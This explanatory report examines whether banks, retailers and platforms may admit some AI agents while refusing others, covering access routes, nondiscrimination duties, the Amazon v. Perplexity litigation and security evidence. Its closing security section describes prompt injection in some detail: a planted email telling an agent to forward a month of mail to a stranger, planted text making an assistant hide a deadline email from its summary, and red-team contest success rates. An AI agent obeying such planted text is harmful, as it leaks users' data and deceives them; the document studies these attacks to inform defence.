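# Should data holders be allowed to trust some AI agents and refuse others?

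## What it means to admit one agent and refuse another

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions for a user, such as reading mail, buying goods or moving money. To do this, it needs accounts and functions that other companies control. The app, service, bank or operating system that provides them is the data holder. During 2026, large companies in banking, retail and travel adopted selective access, admitting some agents and refusing others. Most of those that gave a reason cited security. People now disagree about whether data holders should have this choice or should have to admit on equal terms every agent that a user authorizes.

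Suppose a woman asks her agent to find this month's electricity bill in her mail and pay it from her checking account. She is delegating, which means giving the agent authority to use her own access to both accounts. Her mail service must decide whether the agent may read her messages, and her bank must decide whether it may see her balance and whether it may send money. If she gives the order on a phone, the company behind the operating system can also allow or refuse the agent. If the mail service admits the agent but the bank refuses it, she gets a reminder with the amount due and pays the bill herself.

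It also matters whose agent it is. An agent provider is the company or person that offers or runs the agent, and the bank can call or sue that provider if something goes wrong. A self-run agent is one that the user operates personally, often from open-source code, so the bank can turn only to its own customer. Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity raises the question of whether the customer's permission is enough to give either kind of agent access.

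### Three ways in

The most orderly way for an agent to get access to data is through a programming interface, a set of commands that the data holder publishes for other software to call. At a bank, for example, the agent sends the customer to the bank's login page. She signs in, and the bank asks whether to give the agent certain scopes, which are named, limited permissions such as "read balances". If she agrees, the bank issues a token, a string of characters that the agent attaches to each later request, so the agent never handles her password. The bank can tell from the token which registered software is calling, for which customer and within which scopes. It can reject requests outside those scopes, cap the size of payments, or cancel the token without affecting anything else she uses.

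The brokerage Charles Schwab is testing an arrangement of this kind. EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026) describes a pilot in which traders connect an AI model to Schwab through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that links AI applications with tools and data. Schwab manages the authentication and does not let the model move client funds. The drawback for users is that the interface contains only what the holder chose to include. If a user's bank publishes no command for payments, no agent can pay her bill by this route, however safe the agent is.

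An agent can instead use the website as a person would. The user lets it control a browser where she is already logged in, or gives it her password. The bank then receives roughly the same page requests and clicks that she would have produced herself. If the bank notices signs of automation, such as inhuman speed or a network address in a data center, it can show a puzzle, ask for a code from her phone or cut the connection. But it cannot easily limit the agent to part of the account, because a session started with her password gives the agent all the access she has.

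*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report that relies on unnamed sources, found that many banks cannot tell whether a user directed an agent's actions in her account. One executive described trouble telling agents apart and distinguishing authorized agents from those that had gained access without permission. Zecchini (2026), who tests agents for a web consultancy, finds in *How AI Agents Use Websites, Where They Fail, and What to Fix* that other companies also have little view of what agents do on their sites. He warns that his observations hold only for particular versions, since an agent that failed a task in December may now complete it easily. For the same reason, a filter that recognizes agents by their clumsiness will become outdated.

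Blocking agents this way has another problem. Flanagan (2026) points out in *AI Agents, Accessibility, and an Uncertain Future for the Web* that agents increasingly navigate a page using the same labels and structure that assistive technology uses. A shop that scrambled those labels to confuse agents would also shut out customers who use screen readers.

On a phone, the agent may act through functions of the operating system. Android, for example, has an accessibility service meant for people who have difficulty using a touchscreen. An app that the user approves for it can read the screen and press buttons in other apps. Operating systems also let developers declare actions, such as "send message", that an assistant can call directly. The agent must get past two data holders. The first is Google or Apple, which decides which software may use these functions. The second is the bank, whose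 app runs on the operating system and sees little more than taps. The bank can still defend itself, for example by marking part of a screen as sensitive, and Android will then hide that part from any service that has not declared itself a tool for disabled users. But the bank depends for this defense on the operating system company, which usually has its own agent to promote.

A holder that offers no interface, or a very limited one, gives users a reason to hand over their passwords, which pushes agents toward the route where the holder can see and control the least. JPMorgan Chase is trying to steer agents away from that route. *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026) reports a spokesperson as saying that the bank turns away agents that log in with customers' credentials but supports data sharing that customers authorize through open banking providers, companies that connect banks with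 outside software.

### Whom a refusal covers

A data holder can refuse all agents, all outside agents, one agent by name, or any agent that fails a stated condition. These refusals need quite different justifications, though news reports tend to call them all "blocking".

A general refusal needs a reason that is true of every agent it covers. "We cannot tell who is at the keyboard" might be such a reason on the browser route, but it is much weaker on the interface route, where the token identifies the software. To refuse a named agent, the holder should have facts about that agent, such as an incident, a failed test, or a provider that ignores complaints. Amazon refused a named agent when it declared that Muse, the personal agent Meta launched in September 2026, was breaking Amazon's site policies. If a refusal is conditional, the argument is about the condition and whether the holder can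 check it.

American Express sets a condition of this type, though for a benefit rather than for entry. Under the terms in *The next generation of commerce*, the company's purchase protection covers an agent's errors only if the agent has registered with American Express, uses its developer kit, and sends it a purchase intent that the cardholder has authenticated. A provider can decide whether to meet these terms, but a person running an agent at home may be unable to. A condition can therefore exclude nearly all self-run agents without mentioning them.

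Schwab's pilot began by admitting only one AI model, which in effect refused every other model without any of them having failed a test. Schwab says it will add more models in the coming months. Until it says what requirements a model must meet, outsiders can't tell whether the pilot is an early stage of conditional refusal or simply a choice of partner.

A data holder can admit an agent for some functions and refuse it for others. A bank may let every agent read balances, a few place trades, and none send money.

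### What nondiscrimination requires

A nondiscrimination duty legally requires a data holder to apply the same terms to all comparable agents, including its own. The holder lists its conditions, and any two agents with the same record on those conditions must get the same decision, scopes, speed and price, whoever made them.

A duty to apply the same conditions to every agent would not constrain data holders if they could choose any conditions they liked. A bank could require that an agent be made by the bank itself, and apply that rule evenly to everyone. So the duty also has to limit the conditions to properties that an outside provider could in principle acquire and that bear on a legitimate concern, such as security or cost.

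The duty not to discriminate doesn't limit how strict a data holder's conditions may be. Suppose a bank requires proof of who runs the agent, insurance, the customer's confirmation of each payment, and a good result on a test for prompt injection (text planted in a page or message that an agent mistakes for instructions). If forty agents apply and only two pass, the bank has still met its duty, provided it put its own assistant through the same process. A second bank admits thirty-nine agents without any checks but refuses the fortieth because its maker also sells loans. That bank has discriminated, even though it admits far more agents than the first. A bank that refuses all agents, including its own, has not discriminated.

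Most of the disagreement is about the word "comparable". JPMorgan bars outside agents from acting in customer accounts, and its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, says the bank is building its own tools. A bank in that position can argue that its own agent is different because the bank can inspect the code, watch the agent run, and answer for its mistakes. An agent provider can reply that inspection, monitoring and liability should then be the conditions for access, and that it is willing to meet them. That seems right for providers that can meet those conditions, but a bank may doubt that an outside company's monitoring is as good as its own.

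Nondiscrimination duties commonly include a security exception, which lets a data holder refuse or limit an agent on security grounds. The exception also lends itself to pretext, since a holder can cite security when its real reason is commercial.

### Who refused agents in autumn 2026

Within one week in October, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Schwab all said that outside agents cannot move customers' money, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). All four still let authorized connectors read balances. For the woman with the electricity bill, this means her agent could find the bill and check that she has enough to cover it, but could not pay it.

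Dimon explained JPMorgan's decision on an October 13 earnings call, saying that letting in just any outside agent is too risky for clients and the bank. Hong connects the decision with recent incidents in which agents got into government health data sites without authorization. Those incidents are better evidence of what agents can do than of what happens when a customer sends one to pay a bill. There is less evidence from inside the banks. Mills reports that some agents contacted call centers or took steps that appeared independent of the user's instructions, but mentions no customer who lost money. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately verify the detections. Mills's sources say Morgan Stanley has begun to block outside agents, though its spokesperson said the bank had seen no rogue agents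 on its platforms. The banks acted mainly on what might happen, which does not make the precaution foolish.

Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, has been the most specific. Cohen (2026), in *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*, quotes him as seeing 30 to 50 login attempts a week from a particular agent, a tiny number for a firm of Schwab's size. On the company's October 15 call, he said such logins are not a safe way for clients to reach Schwab. Barmann (2026), in *Banks Are Freaking Out Over Personal AI Agents Accessing Customer Accounts*, cites Reuters for another of his reasons: "we want to have control over authentication and the experience." Authentication is a security matter, but control over the experience is at least partly a commercial one, and Schwab introduced its own assistant, Charley, in late September.

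Other firms that hold customers' savings have set different limits on agents. According to Cohen, Robinhood announced in May that customers could connect outside agents that trade shares and make card purchases without approval of each transaction. The German bank Scalable Capital opened its platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in August, but users must approve every trade, and the assistants cannot make payments or withdrawals. Schwab itself has clients who trade through AI models. Allowing trades but forbidding transfers makes some sense, since a client still owns whatever is left after a bad trade but may be unable to recover transferred money. Still, if Robinhood can accept purchases without approval, the nature of the business does not by itself require a ban.

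Outside finance, the stated reasons are different or missing. Yelp told TechCrunch that it admits only agents that pay for its data licensing program, and Delta Air Lines stops agents from booking tickets, according to an excerpt from The Verge in Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026). The excerpt gives no reason for Delta's block. Yelp's condition has nothing to do with safety; Neely (2026), in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*, calls it a price list, not a principle. Earlier in the year, eBay changed its user agreement to forbid "buy-for-me agents" and similar automated ordering without its prior permission, so it can still admit agents it chooses.

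Retailers are split over whether to admit AI agents. Slashdot lists Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy among the chains that let Muse shop on their sites under partnerships with Meta, and Shopify has opened its storefronts to agents. According to Neely, Meta argues that companies that block Muse are turning away the customer behind the agent.

Websites may also block some agents by accident. Anti-bot systems look for visitors that behave like fraudsters or scrapers (programs that copy a site's contents in bulk), and a legitimate agent can look much the same. Parvez (2026), in *Why Some Websites Are Blocking AI Agents From Accessing The Web*, lists such mistaken detection as a cause separate from security policy and deliberate manual blocking. Cars.com and Amtrak could be examples. Users say that agents that used to work on those sites no longer do. The Verge took this as a sign of quiet blocking,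 but a stricter filter would look the same from outside. The user loses the same service either way, but an accidental block has no reason behind it that anyone could examine, and the company may not know it has refused anyone.

### Four candidate rules

Data holders could be free to admit or refuse any agent without explaining why, which is how most of the companies above behaved. A holder knows its own systems, can act within the hour, and often bears the loss. Competition provides some check, because a Schwab client who wants an agent to trade and shop for her can move to Robinhood. It is a weaker check on a phone's operating system, or on a bank that holds someone's mortgage.

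A milder rule lets the holder choose but requires it to publish its criteria, give reasons to any provider it refuses, and accept review by a regulator, court or other outside body. The criteria could include an agent's safety record, which is the evidence of how it has behaved in incidents, tests and audits. They could also require attestation, which is cryptographic evidence of who runs an agent, what software it is, or who authorized it. Under this rule, Schwab would have to publish its criteria for admitting models to its pilot. But review is slow and agents change with every new version, so a ruling may apply to software that is no longer in use.

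Data holders could also leave the judgment to a certification body that checks agents against published criteria. Holders would admit the agents it certifies and refuse the rest, and a provider would need only one certificate instead of applying to thousands of holders separately. Card networks are one candidate for something like this role. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies, in American Banker's *Mastercard accelerates AI shopping ahead of the holidays*, expect that the networks can build trust by registering agents and setting rules on liability and disputes. But a card network earns money from the purchases that agents make, and a hobbyist who runs their own agent is unlikely to pay for an audit.

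The last rule puts the burden on the holder, which must admit any agent the user authorizes, on the same terms as its own, unless it can show that a narrow exception applies. The bank would have to let the electricity payment through or identify a problem with this particular agent. The rule's effect depends on the exception. If a general worry about agents is enough, the holder can again refuse any agent it likes, but if the holder has to prove harm, the bank must wait for a customer to lose money. Someone would also have to cover the loss when an agent the bank never wanted sends money to the wrong account. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Jamie Dimon warns AI agents accessing bank accounts shift liability to customers* (2026) relays a post on X saying Dimon has warned customers that responsibility for misuse could shift when they give agents access. Bank of America is writing liability rules with agent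 developers.

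## Whether the user's permission is enough

The woman with the electricity bill can already read her own mail and move her own money. Her agent would only do what she could do herself in ten minutes. Many people conclude that her permission should be enough, and that her choice of software is no concern of her bank or mail service.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) defends a version of the view that the user's permission is enough. It argues that a user is entitled to use her account, and that an agent acting with her authority exercises her entitlement, not its own. A data holder that refuses her agent is therefore refusing her, and it needs a special reason to do so. The paper compares the agent to a surrogate who makes medical decisions for a patient. The surrogate acts with the patient's authority in a situation the patient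 cannot handle alone, so blocking the surrogate blocks the patient. Perplexity put the point more bluntly when Amazon sued it in November 2025. According to Payments Dive, Perplexity wrote that Amazon does not believe in "your right to hire labor".

The delegation argument favors the agent by default, but a data holder can still justify refusing it. Pattison and colleagues accept fraud, server load and other people's privacy as grounds for restriction, as long as the restriction is proportionate to a concrete risk. They also require the agent to identify itself and stay within the authority the user gave it. An agent that collects training data for its maker while booking a user's flight has exceeded that authority. Perplexity's browser, Comet, might not have met these conditions. Amazon alleged that Comet's assistant entered customers' accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent,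 according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Someone could accept the delegation argument and still side with Amazon on that point.

### What the user is entitled to

Amazon disputes the claim about entitlement. In September 2026, customers who had sent Meta's agent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a popup saying that an unauthorized agent's access violated the Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed" (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). On Amazon's view, a customer has access only on certain terms, and if those terms exclude agents, she has no right to delegate her access to one.

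That is a good answer to a claim about her present rights, if the terms are valid, but a weaker one to Pattison and colleagues, who are arguing about which terms a holder should be free to write. They argue that a site should not make access depend on which browser a customer uses, and they regard the agent as the same kind of tool. If a shop's terms required customers to use the shop's own browser, few people would think the customers' agreement settled whether the rule was fair.

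In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) distinguish what a user may do in her account from how she may do it. She may already check her balance and pay a bill. The dispute is over who decides whether she must do these things by hand. Their proposed delegation right would let her choose software to do them. She could revoke the permission at any time, and the agent would act as her representative, not as a new account owner, and could do nothing that she could not. The right would not allow an agent to bypass security systems or ignore limits on how often it may send requests, and it would not force a data holder to open up unrestricted interfaces.

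However, how someone uses an account can affect other people. In March 2026 an agent called TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia pages and writing new ones. Anyone may edit Wikipedia, but volunteers review the changes, and hundreds of such agents could overwhelm them. The volunteers banned it, and Pattison and colleagues consider the ban compatible with their own principles. They also say platforms told them that an agent answering a single query may cause twenty times as much traffic as a human user. An agent paying one electricity bill puts no such strain on a bank. The claim that an agent merely exercises the user's entitlement is convincing when the agent does roughly what she would have done, at roughly her pace, but less so when it does far more than any person could.

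### Lending an account to a person

Data holders often forbid customers to lend their accounts to other people. If a bank may refuse to let a customer's brother use her account, it seems the bank may also refuse her AI agent. Pattison and colleagues reply that bans on lending protect sales. A brother who watches films on his sister's subscription gets something he would otherwise have to pay for, whereas an agent gets no private benefit from the films and would never have been a customer.

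This argument is only partly convincing. The software gains nothing, but the company that runs it may charge a subscription, earn commissions from shops or learn from what the agent sees. Payments Dive reports that Amazon's lawsuit accuses Perplexity of misappropriating the benefits of Prime membership, so Amazon evidently thinks a provider can take something of value through a customer's account. Banks also tell customers to keep their passwords secret mainly for security, rather than to prevent lost sales. A brother or an agent with her password can empty the account, and the bank may be unable to tell whether she did it herself.

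However, banks accept some human delegates. When a customer signs a power of attorney, the bank can check the document, record the delegate's name and hold the delegate to the document's limits. The comparison with lending therefore gives a bank good reason to demand that an agent identify itself and accept limits, but much less reason to refuse every agent.

Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps. Constantin reports that Amazon spokesperson Lara Hendrickson said apps offering to buy from other businesses should operate openly and respect those businesses' decisions about whether to take part. But a neighbor who picks up someone's dinner needs no special permission from the restaurant, while a delivery app makes a business of offering the restaurant's meals to the public. Muse is like the neighbor in that each customer sends it on her own errand, and like the delivery app in that Meta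 offers it to the public. Because Meta is running a business, Amazon can reasonably ask it to identify its agent and deal with complaints, but that doesn't mean Amazon should decide whether a customer may have help with her shopping.

### Other people's data

An agent looking for a user's electricity bill might also read messages from her sister and her doctor, who never gave it permission. Zhang and Xu would not protect an agent that exposes other people's data beyond what its task requires. The user is already allowed to read these messages and forward them to anyone she likes, as a defender of delegation can reply, but an agent could copy the whole mailbox rather than the few messages a person would forward.

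The mail service could solve much of this problem by letting the agent read only messages from the electricity company. If the service's own assistant reads the same mailbox, the service can't cite the sister's privacy as a reason to refuse only outside agents, unless those agents treat her messages worse.

An outside agent might treat the people whose information is in an account worse if it sends copies of that information elsewhere. When a user asks the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser to find something on Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the appeals court's description of this process. A screenshot can include the user's address, past orders or the name of someone receiving a gift. Amazon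 says that Meta's agent, Muse, appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta says that Muse keeps anything a user shares in secure storage and "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods".

The user can agree to the copying of her own data, and may think the help is worth it. But revoking the agent's access does not delete the copies. A court can order their destruction, as a district judge did when she ruled for Amazon in March 2026 and ordered Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data it had obtained, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. A data holder therefore has good reason to ask what a provider copies and how long it keeps the copies. This concern largely disappears when the user runs the agent herself and its model runs on her own computer.

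### Who would pay to build the service

Data holders have spent money on their services and may spend less in future if they must let in agents that reduce their income. Amazon told Business Insider that agents bypass the personalization built into its shopping pages. Sites funded by advertising have a more obvious problem, since an agent may never load the ads. US antitrust law generally imposes no duty to help a competitor, partly because forced sharing can discourage investment.

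Pattison and colleagues answer that the law lets people use ad blockers, and that an agent which skips the ads is no different. But a newspaper may also refuse to show its articles to a reader who is using an ad blocker. The comparison therefore supports a user's freedom to use an agent, but it doesn't show that a data holder must admit the agent. Their more promising answer is that agents could make small payments for what they use, and holders could restrict them where they impose real costs. A shop that loses advertising income could then charge agents for access instead of banning them, though a fee charged only to outside agents could also be a way of excluding them.

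Zhang and Xu point out that agent providers and users have to invest too. In their model, a user, an agent provider and a data holder each spend money before they know the terms on which they will deal with one another. The user sets up her routines, the provider adapts its agent to the holder's service, and the holder builds logins and fraud checks. No contract can cover everything that might happen later, so the three bargain over the gains after they have spent the money. Each party's share is its Shapley value, which is the average of what it adds across all the orders in which the three could join the deal.

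Suppose, for example, that automated bill payment is worth $120 if the user, the agent's provider and the bank all cooperate, and that the bank can veto it. No two of them can produce anything without the third, so each gets $40. A provider that must first spend $42 adapting its agent to the bank will stay away, even though the service would be worth $120. Economists call this a hold-up problem, in which the provider does not invest because the bank could later demand too much of the gain.

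Now suppose that the user has a right to delegate, and that she and the provider can produce $90 without the bank's help. The bank adds the remaining $30 only when it joins last, which happens in two of the six possible orders. Its share therefore falls to $10, while the user and the provider get $55 each. The provider now goes ahead. But if the bank's contribution is a fraud check that costs $20 to build, the bank will not build it, because it would get back only $10.

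Zhang and Xu find another problem with giving users full control. The provider does not bear all the harm its agent may cause. Suppose a safeguard costs the provider $10 and prevents $25 in losses, $20 of which would fall on the bank and its other customers. The provider would spend $10 to save itself $5, so it has no financial reason to install the safeguard.

Their compromise, certified delegation, resembles using a certification body. Holders must admit any agent that passes checks on matters such as user authorization, audits and limits on data collection. In their simulations, this can waste less value than giving either side full control. They present the simulations as illustrations, not as estimates of any real dispute. The benefit depends on a standard that someone can check reliably and at a bearable cost.

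In the model, user control does better when users and agents create most of the value and could get around a block anyway, while holder control does better when the main concerns are secure infrastructure, identity protection or other people's privacy. This suggests that someone comparing prices in a shop has a stronger claim to delegate to an agent than someone moving money at a bank.

### What the courts decided before Comet

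US courts have mostly dealt with the narrower question of whether software breaks the law against hacking when it enters an account with the user's permission but against the holder's wishes. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which provides for criminal penalties and civil suits, prohibits obtaining information by intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorization or by exceeding authorized access. Whether such software violates the Act therefore depends largely on whether the user's or the holder's authorization counts.

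In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), users' permission was not enough once the data holder had objected. Power Ventures ran a site that combined a person's social network accounts in one place. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that Facebook could revoke the company's access even though users had voluntarily shared their credentials. A legal summary on Mondaq explains that after Facebook sent a letter telling the company to stop, further access was unauthorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA).

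The Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had used his valid login to look up a license plate for money. The court held that people exceed their authorized access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they misuse information they are allowed to see. It did not decide whether a contract alone can put part of a computer off limits.

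*hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* concerned a company that copied public LinkedIn profiles. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit concluded that the CFAA probably does not cover pages that anyone can see without logging in. The ruling is little help to an agent that needs access to someone's bank account, which is behind a login. As Pattison and colleagues note, the district court later affirmed that a platform may still block automated access if its terms of service ban it.

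### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon had reportedly asked Perplexity to keep its agents out of the store about a year before it sued. Perplexity agreed but began sending them again when it released Comet, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon blocks Perplexity from sending its AI agents to purchase goods* (2025). Amazon tried technical blocks and sent a letter demanding that Perplexity stop. In November 2025 it sued under the CFAA and a similar California law. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) quotes Amazon's claim that Perplexity was trespassing, even if the trespass "involves code rather than a lockpick".

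On March 9, 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the court decides the case. She found that Amazon would probably win because Amazon itself had not authorized Perplexity's access, whether or not its customers had. Her reasoning was close to that in *Power Ventures*. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on March 17 that the appeals court had put the order on hold before it took effect.

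On August 4 a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. The panel concluded that Perplexity was not accessing Amazon's computers, so it did not have to decide whether the customer's permission outweighs Amazon's refusal. Perplexity had compared its assistant to a browser feature that fills in an address automatically. According to the law firm ZwillGen, Amazon replied that Perplexity's servers sent the assistant instructions for navigating the store, so Perplexity was responsible for the assistant's actions. The panel held that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the customer using it was the one accessing Amazon.

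The panel also worried that Amazon's theory might expose ordinary customers to criminal liability for using an agent. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) explains that the panel invoked the rule of lenity, under which courts read unclear criminal laws in favor of the accused. The panel reached the same conclusion under the California law. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

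The panel thus accepted something close to the main premise of the delegation argument, that the agent is the user's own means of access, but it did not conclude that Amazon must allow the agent.

### What a data holder can still do

Amazon can no longer rely on the CFAA to keep Comet out, at least on the facts the panel considered. But a customer's freedom to try an agent does not oblige Amazon to serve that agent. The panel said it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and it left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds. McCarthy quotes a footnote in which the panel said Amazon may still regulate access "via private terms of service for its users".

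A holder doesn't need a court's permission to block an agent by technical means. Amazon asked Meta to remove it from Muse, Meta declined, and Amazon blocked Muse less than seven weeks after the ruling. *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026) explains that Amazon relied on its Conditions of Use because the CFAA was no longer available and robots.txt was no help. A website uses a robots.txt file to tell automated visitors where they may go, but Muse gave no name for the file to list.

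Data holders can also punish the user. Nikita Bier, head of product at X, threatened to ban people who experimented with one kind of automated access, according to Pattison and colleagues. A user with years of messages in an account may give up her agent rather than risk losing them.

Contract terms also apply more naturally to the customer than to the agent provider, which may never have agreed to them. If the customer is the one accessing Amazon, she may also be the one breaking its rules. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what claims Amazon could now bring against Perplexity's users. He worries that people could face serious legal trouble for failing to check whether they have permission to visit each site. But he also asks why the law shouldn't support Amazon's clearly stated wishes. He writes that website operators need some power to stop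 attacks, but will claim more of it than they should.

Amazon is unlikely to sue large numbers of its own shoppers, so the main risk to users is probably having their accounts closed. A holder might still sue a provider for trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone's property. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a court stopped a program that generated about 1.5 percent of eBay's daily traffic. But in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's highest court rejected such a claim over mass emails that had not damaged or impaired Intel's servers. The claim would therefore be hard to use against agents that pay a few bills.

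### Why Comet's design matters

The August ruling depends heavily on how Comet works. The customer's own browser contacts Amazon, and Perplexity's servers communicate only with the browser. The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* notes that the panel concluded Perplexity does not communicate directly with Amazon's servers. The digital rights group EFF had argued this in a brief, and the panel wrote that EFF's explanation described the system "most clearly".

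If an agent instead runs on its provider's computers and logs in from there with the customer's credentials, a court might find that the provider is accessing the site. *Power Ventures* could then apply, since the panel distinguished that case from Comet's and did not overrule it. Goldman expects courts to look closely at how much a provider helps its users, and says the point at which the provider becomes responsible is still undefined.

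Where an agent runs is a poor guide to its safety. A company that runs agents on its own servers can monitor them and shut them all down if something goes wrong. An agent that a user runs on her own laptop may have nobody monitoring it, yet she has the stronger argument under this ruling because no company acts as an intermediary between her and the website. The ruling therefore does little to help data holders decide which agents deserve their trust.

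### Where the case stands

On August 18 Amazon asked for a larger group of the court's judges to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. It argued that the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set the terms on which "potentially destructive AI agents" may enter their systems, MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* reports. On September 10 the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to stop Comet and left the panel's decision in place.

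Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21, the day after it began blocking Muse. According to Constantin, Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. That accusation could matter a great deal if it concerns how Comet reaches Amazon, because the August ruling depends on the panel's understanding of that access.

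Even if Perplexity wins the case, Amazon could keep trying to block Comet by technical means. Users would probably need new legislation to gain a right to have their agents admitted. One example is the AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner released as a discussion draft in June 2026.

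## The security case for choosing among agents

A user with a good claim to delegate may still have to accept limits if her agent endangers other people. A bank that chooses among agents on security grounds needs four claims to be true: that some agents are much riskier than others, that their failures hurt people who never agreed to use them, that the bank can tell the safer agents from the riskier ones, and that refusing the riskier ones leaves less harm overall. If every agent were equally risky, the bank would have reason to refuse all of them or none, and if only the user could lose, she could fairly say that the risk was hers to take.

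### How planted text takes over an agent

The most detailed comparisons between agents concern prompt injection. Suppose the woman with the electricity bill lets her agent go through her mail every morning. A stranger sends her an email that looks like an advertisement but includes a sentence instructing the agent to forward the last month of her messages to an outside address. The next morning, the agent fetches the new mail and passes the text to its AI model, along with her request to look for bills.

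The model receives her request and the stranger's sentence as parts of the same text. *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent has no reliable way to treat the user's words as instructions and everything else as information. If the model mistakes the stranger's sentence for an instruction, the agent calls the mail service's forwarding command, using the access she gave it. The mail service receives a valid request from an agent its customer approved, so it sends the messages, and the agent then tells her that her bill is due on Friday.

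Anthropic gives a similar example in the system card, or safety document, that it published with its Claude Fable 5.1 model in 2026. The attacker doesn't need to pick a victim, because the same email can go to a thousand inboxes and take over any vulnerable agent that summarizes it.

The user may never find out about such an attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail. Text planted in a marketing message makes the assistant mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A mail service could prevent the forwarding in the earlier example by giving the agent read-only access, but the agent might still give its user a false summary.

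### How much agents differ

In 2025 almost 2,000 people competed to make 22 AI models break their rules while working as agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts and more than 62,000 successes, or roughly one in thirty. Every model failed repeatedly on every type of forbidden behavior. Some attacks came from the supposed user rather than from planted text, so the contest only partly tested prompt injection.

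The contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe tested only attacks that used planted text. Gray Swan, a company that looks for weaknesses in AI models, ran it with help from several AI developers and two government institutes. In it, 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Each contestant controlled one email, file or web page in a simulated task. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the model took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it. Attacks succeeded 0.5 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5 percent of the time against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

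More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model Kimi K2 have similar scores on a test of difficult science questions, but attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded only 4.8 percent of the time. Dziemian and colleagues think a developer's training methods matter more than a model's general ability. They warn that their rates are an upper bound, because contestants could read the whole conversation before writing an attack and knew which action to aim for. Gray Swan also asked some companies to switch off protective filters.

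Gray Swan has since turned the attacks that worked on many models into a standard test. Anthropic reports results from it, based on 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. An attacker's chance of succeeding within 15 tries was 2.0 percent against Opus 5, 16.5 percent against Meta's Muse Spark, 20.0 percent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9 percent against GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna and Sol are versions of the same OpenAI model, so a bank would learn little about an agent's security from the provider's name alone.

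A later version of the test has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The system card for Fable 5.1 gives rates of 1.0 percent for that model, 4.8 percent for Opus 5 and 9.2 percent for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest competitor. Most other companies' models were between 24 and 53 percent. Anthropic has an interest in publishing a comparison that it wins, but Gray Swan conducted the test. The Claude models also ran without their special protections against prompt injection, while the competitors' models may have had theirs.

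These are mostly tests of models, but a data holder has to admit or refuse a whole agent. Wang and colleagues tested two agents that operate a browser, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, each with GPT-5 and then with Gemini 2.5 Flash. They gave the agents tasks in a working copy of an online shop and, to attack them, planted text in places that an ordinary reviewer or seller could edit. Over 3,168 runs, the attacks' success rates ranged from 42 to 69 percent. The choice of model mattered more in one agent than in the other.

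Products that people already use also differ in how easily planted text can manipulate them. *Voluntary Servitude* (2026) tested four browser agents by having each read a page with planted text and recommend a product, 20 times each. Microsoft's Edge with Copilot recommended the attacker's product every time, Perplexity's Comet 60 percent of the time, and OpenAI's Codex browser 20 percent of the time. These percentages are rough because they come from one page and 20 trials per agent, but the difference between Edge and Codex is too large to be due to chance.

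The claim that agents differ materially in risk therefore holds up well, but it doesn't show that the best ones are safe. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The title refers to Anthropic's finding that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 simulated browser environments with all the product's safeguards on.

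### Harm to people who did not choose the agent

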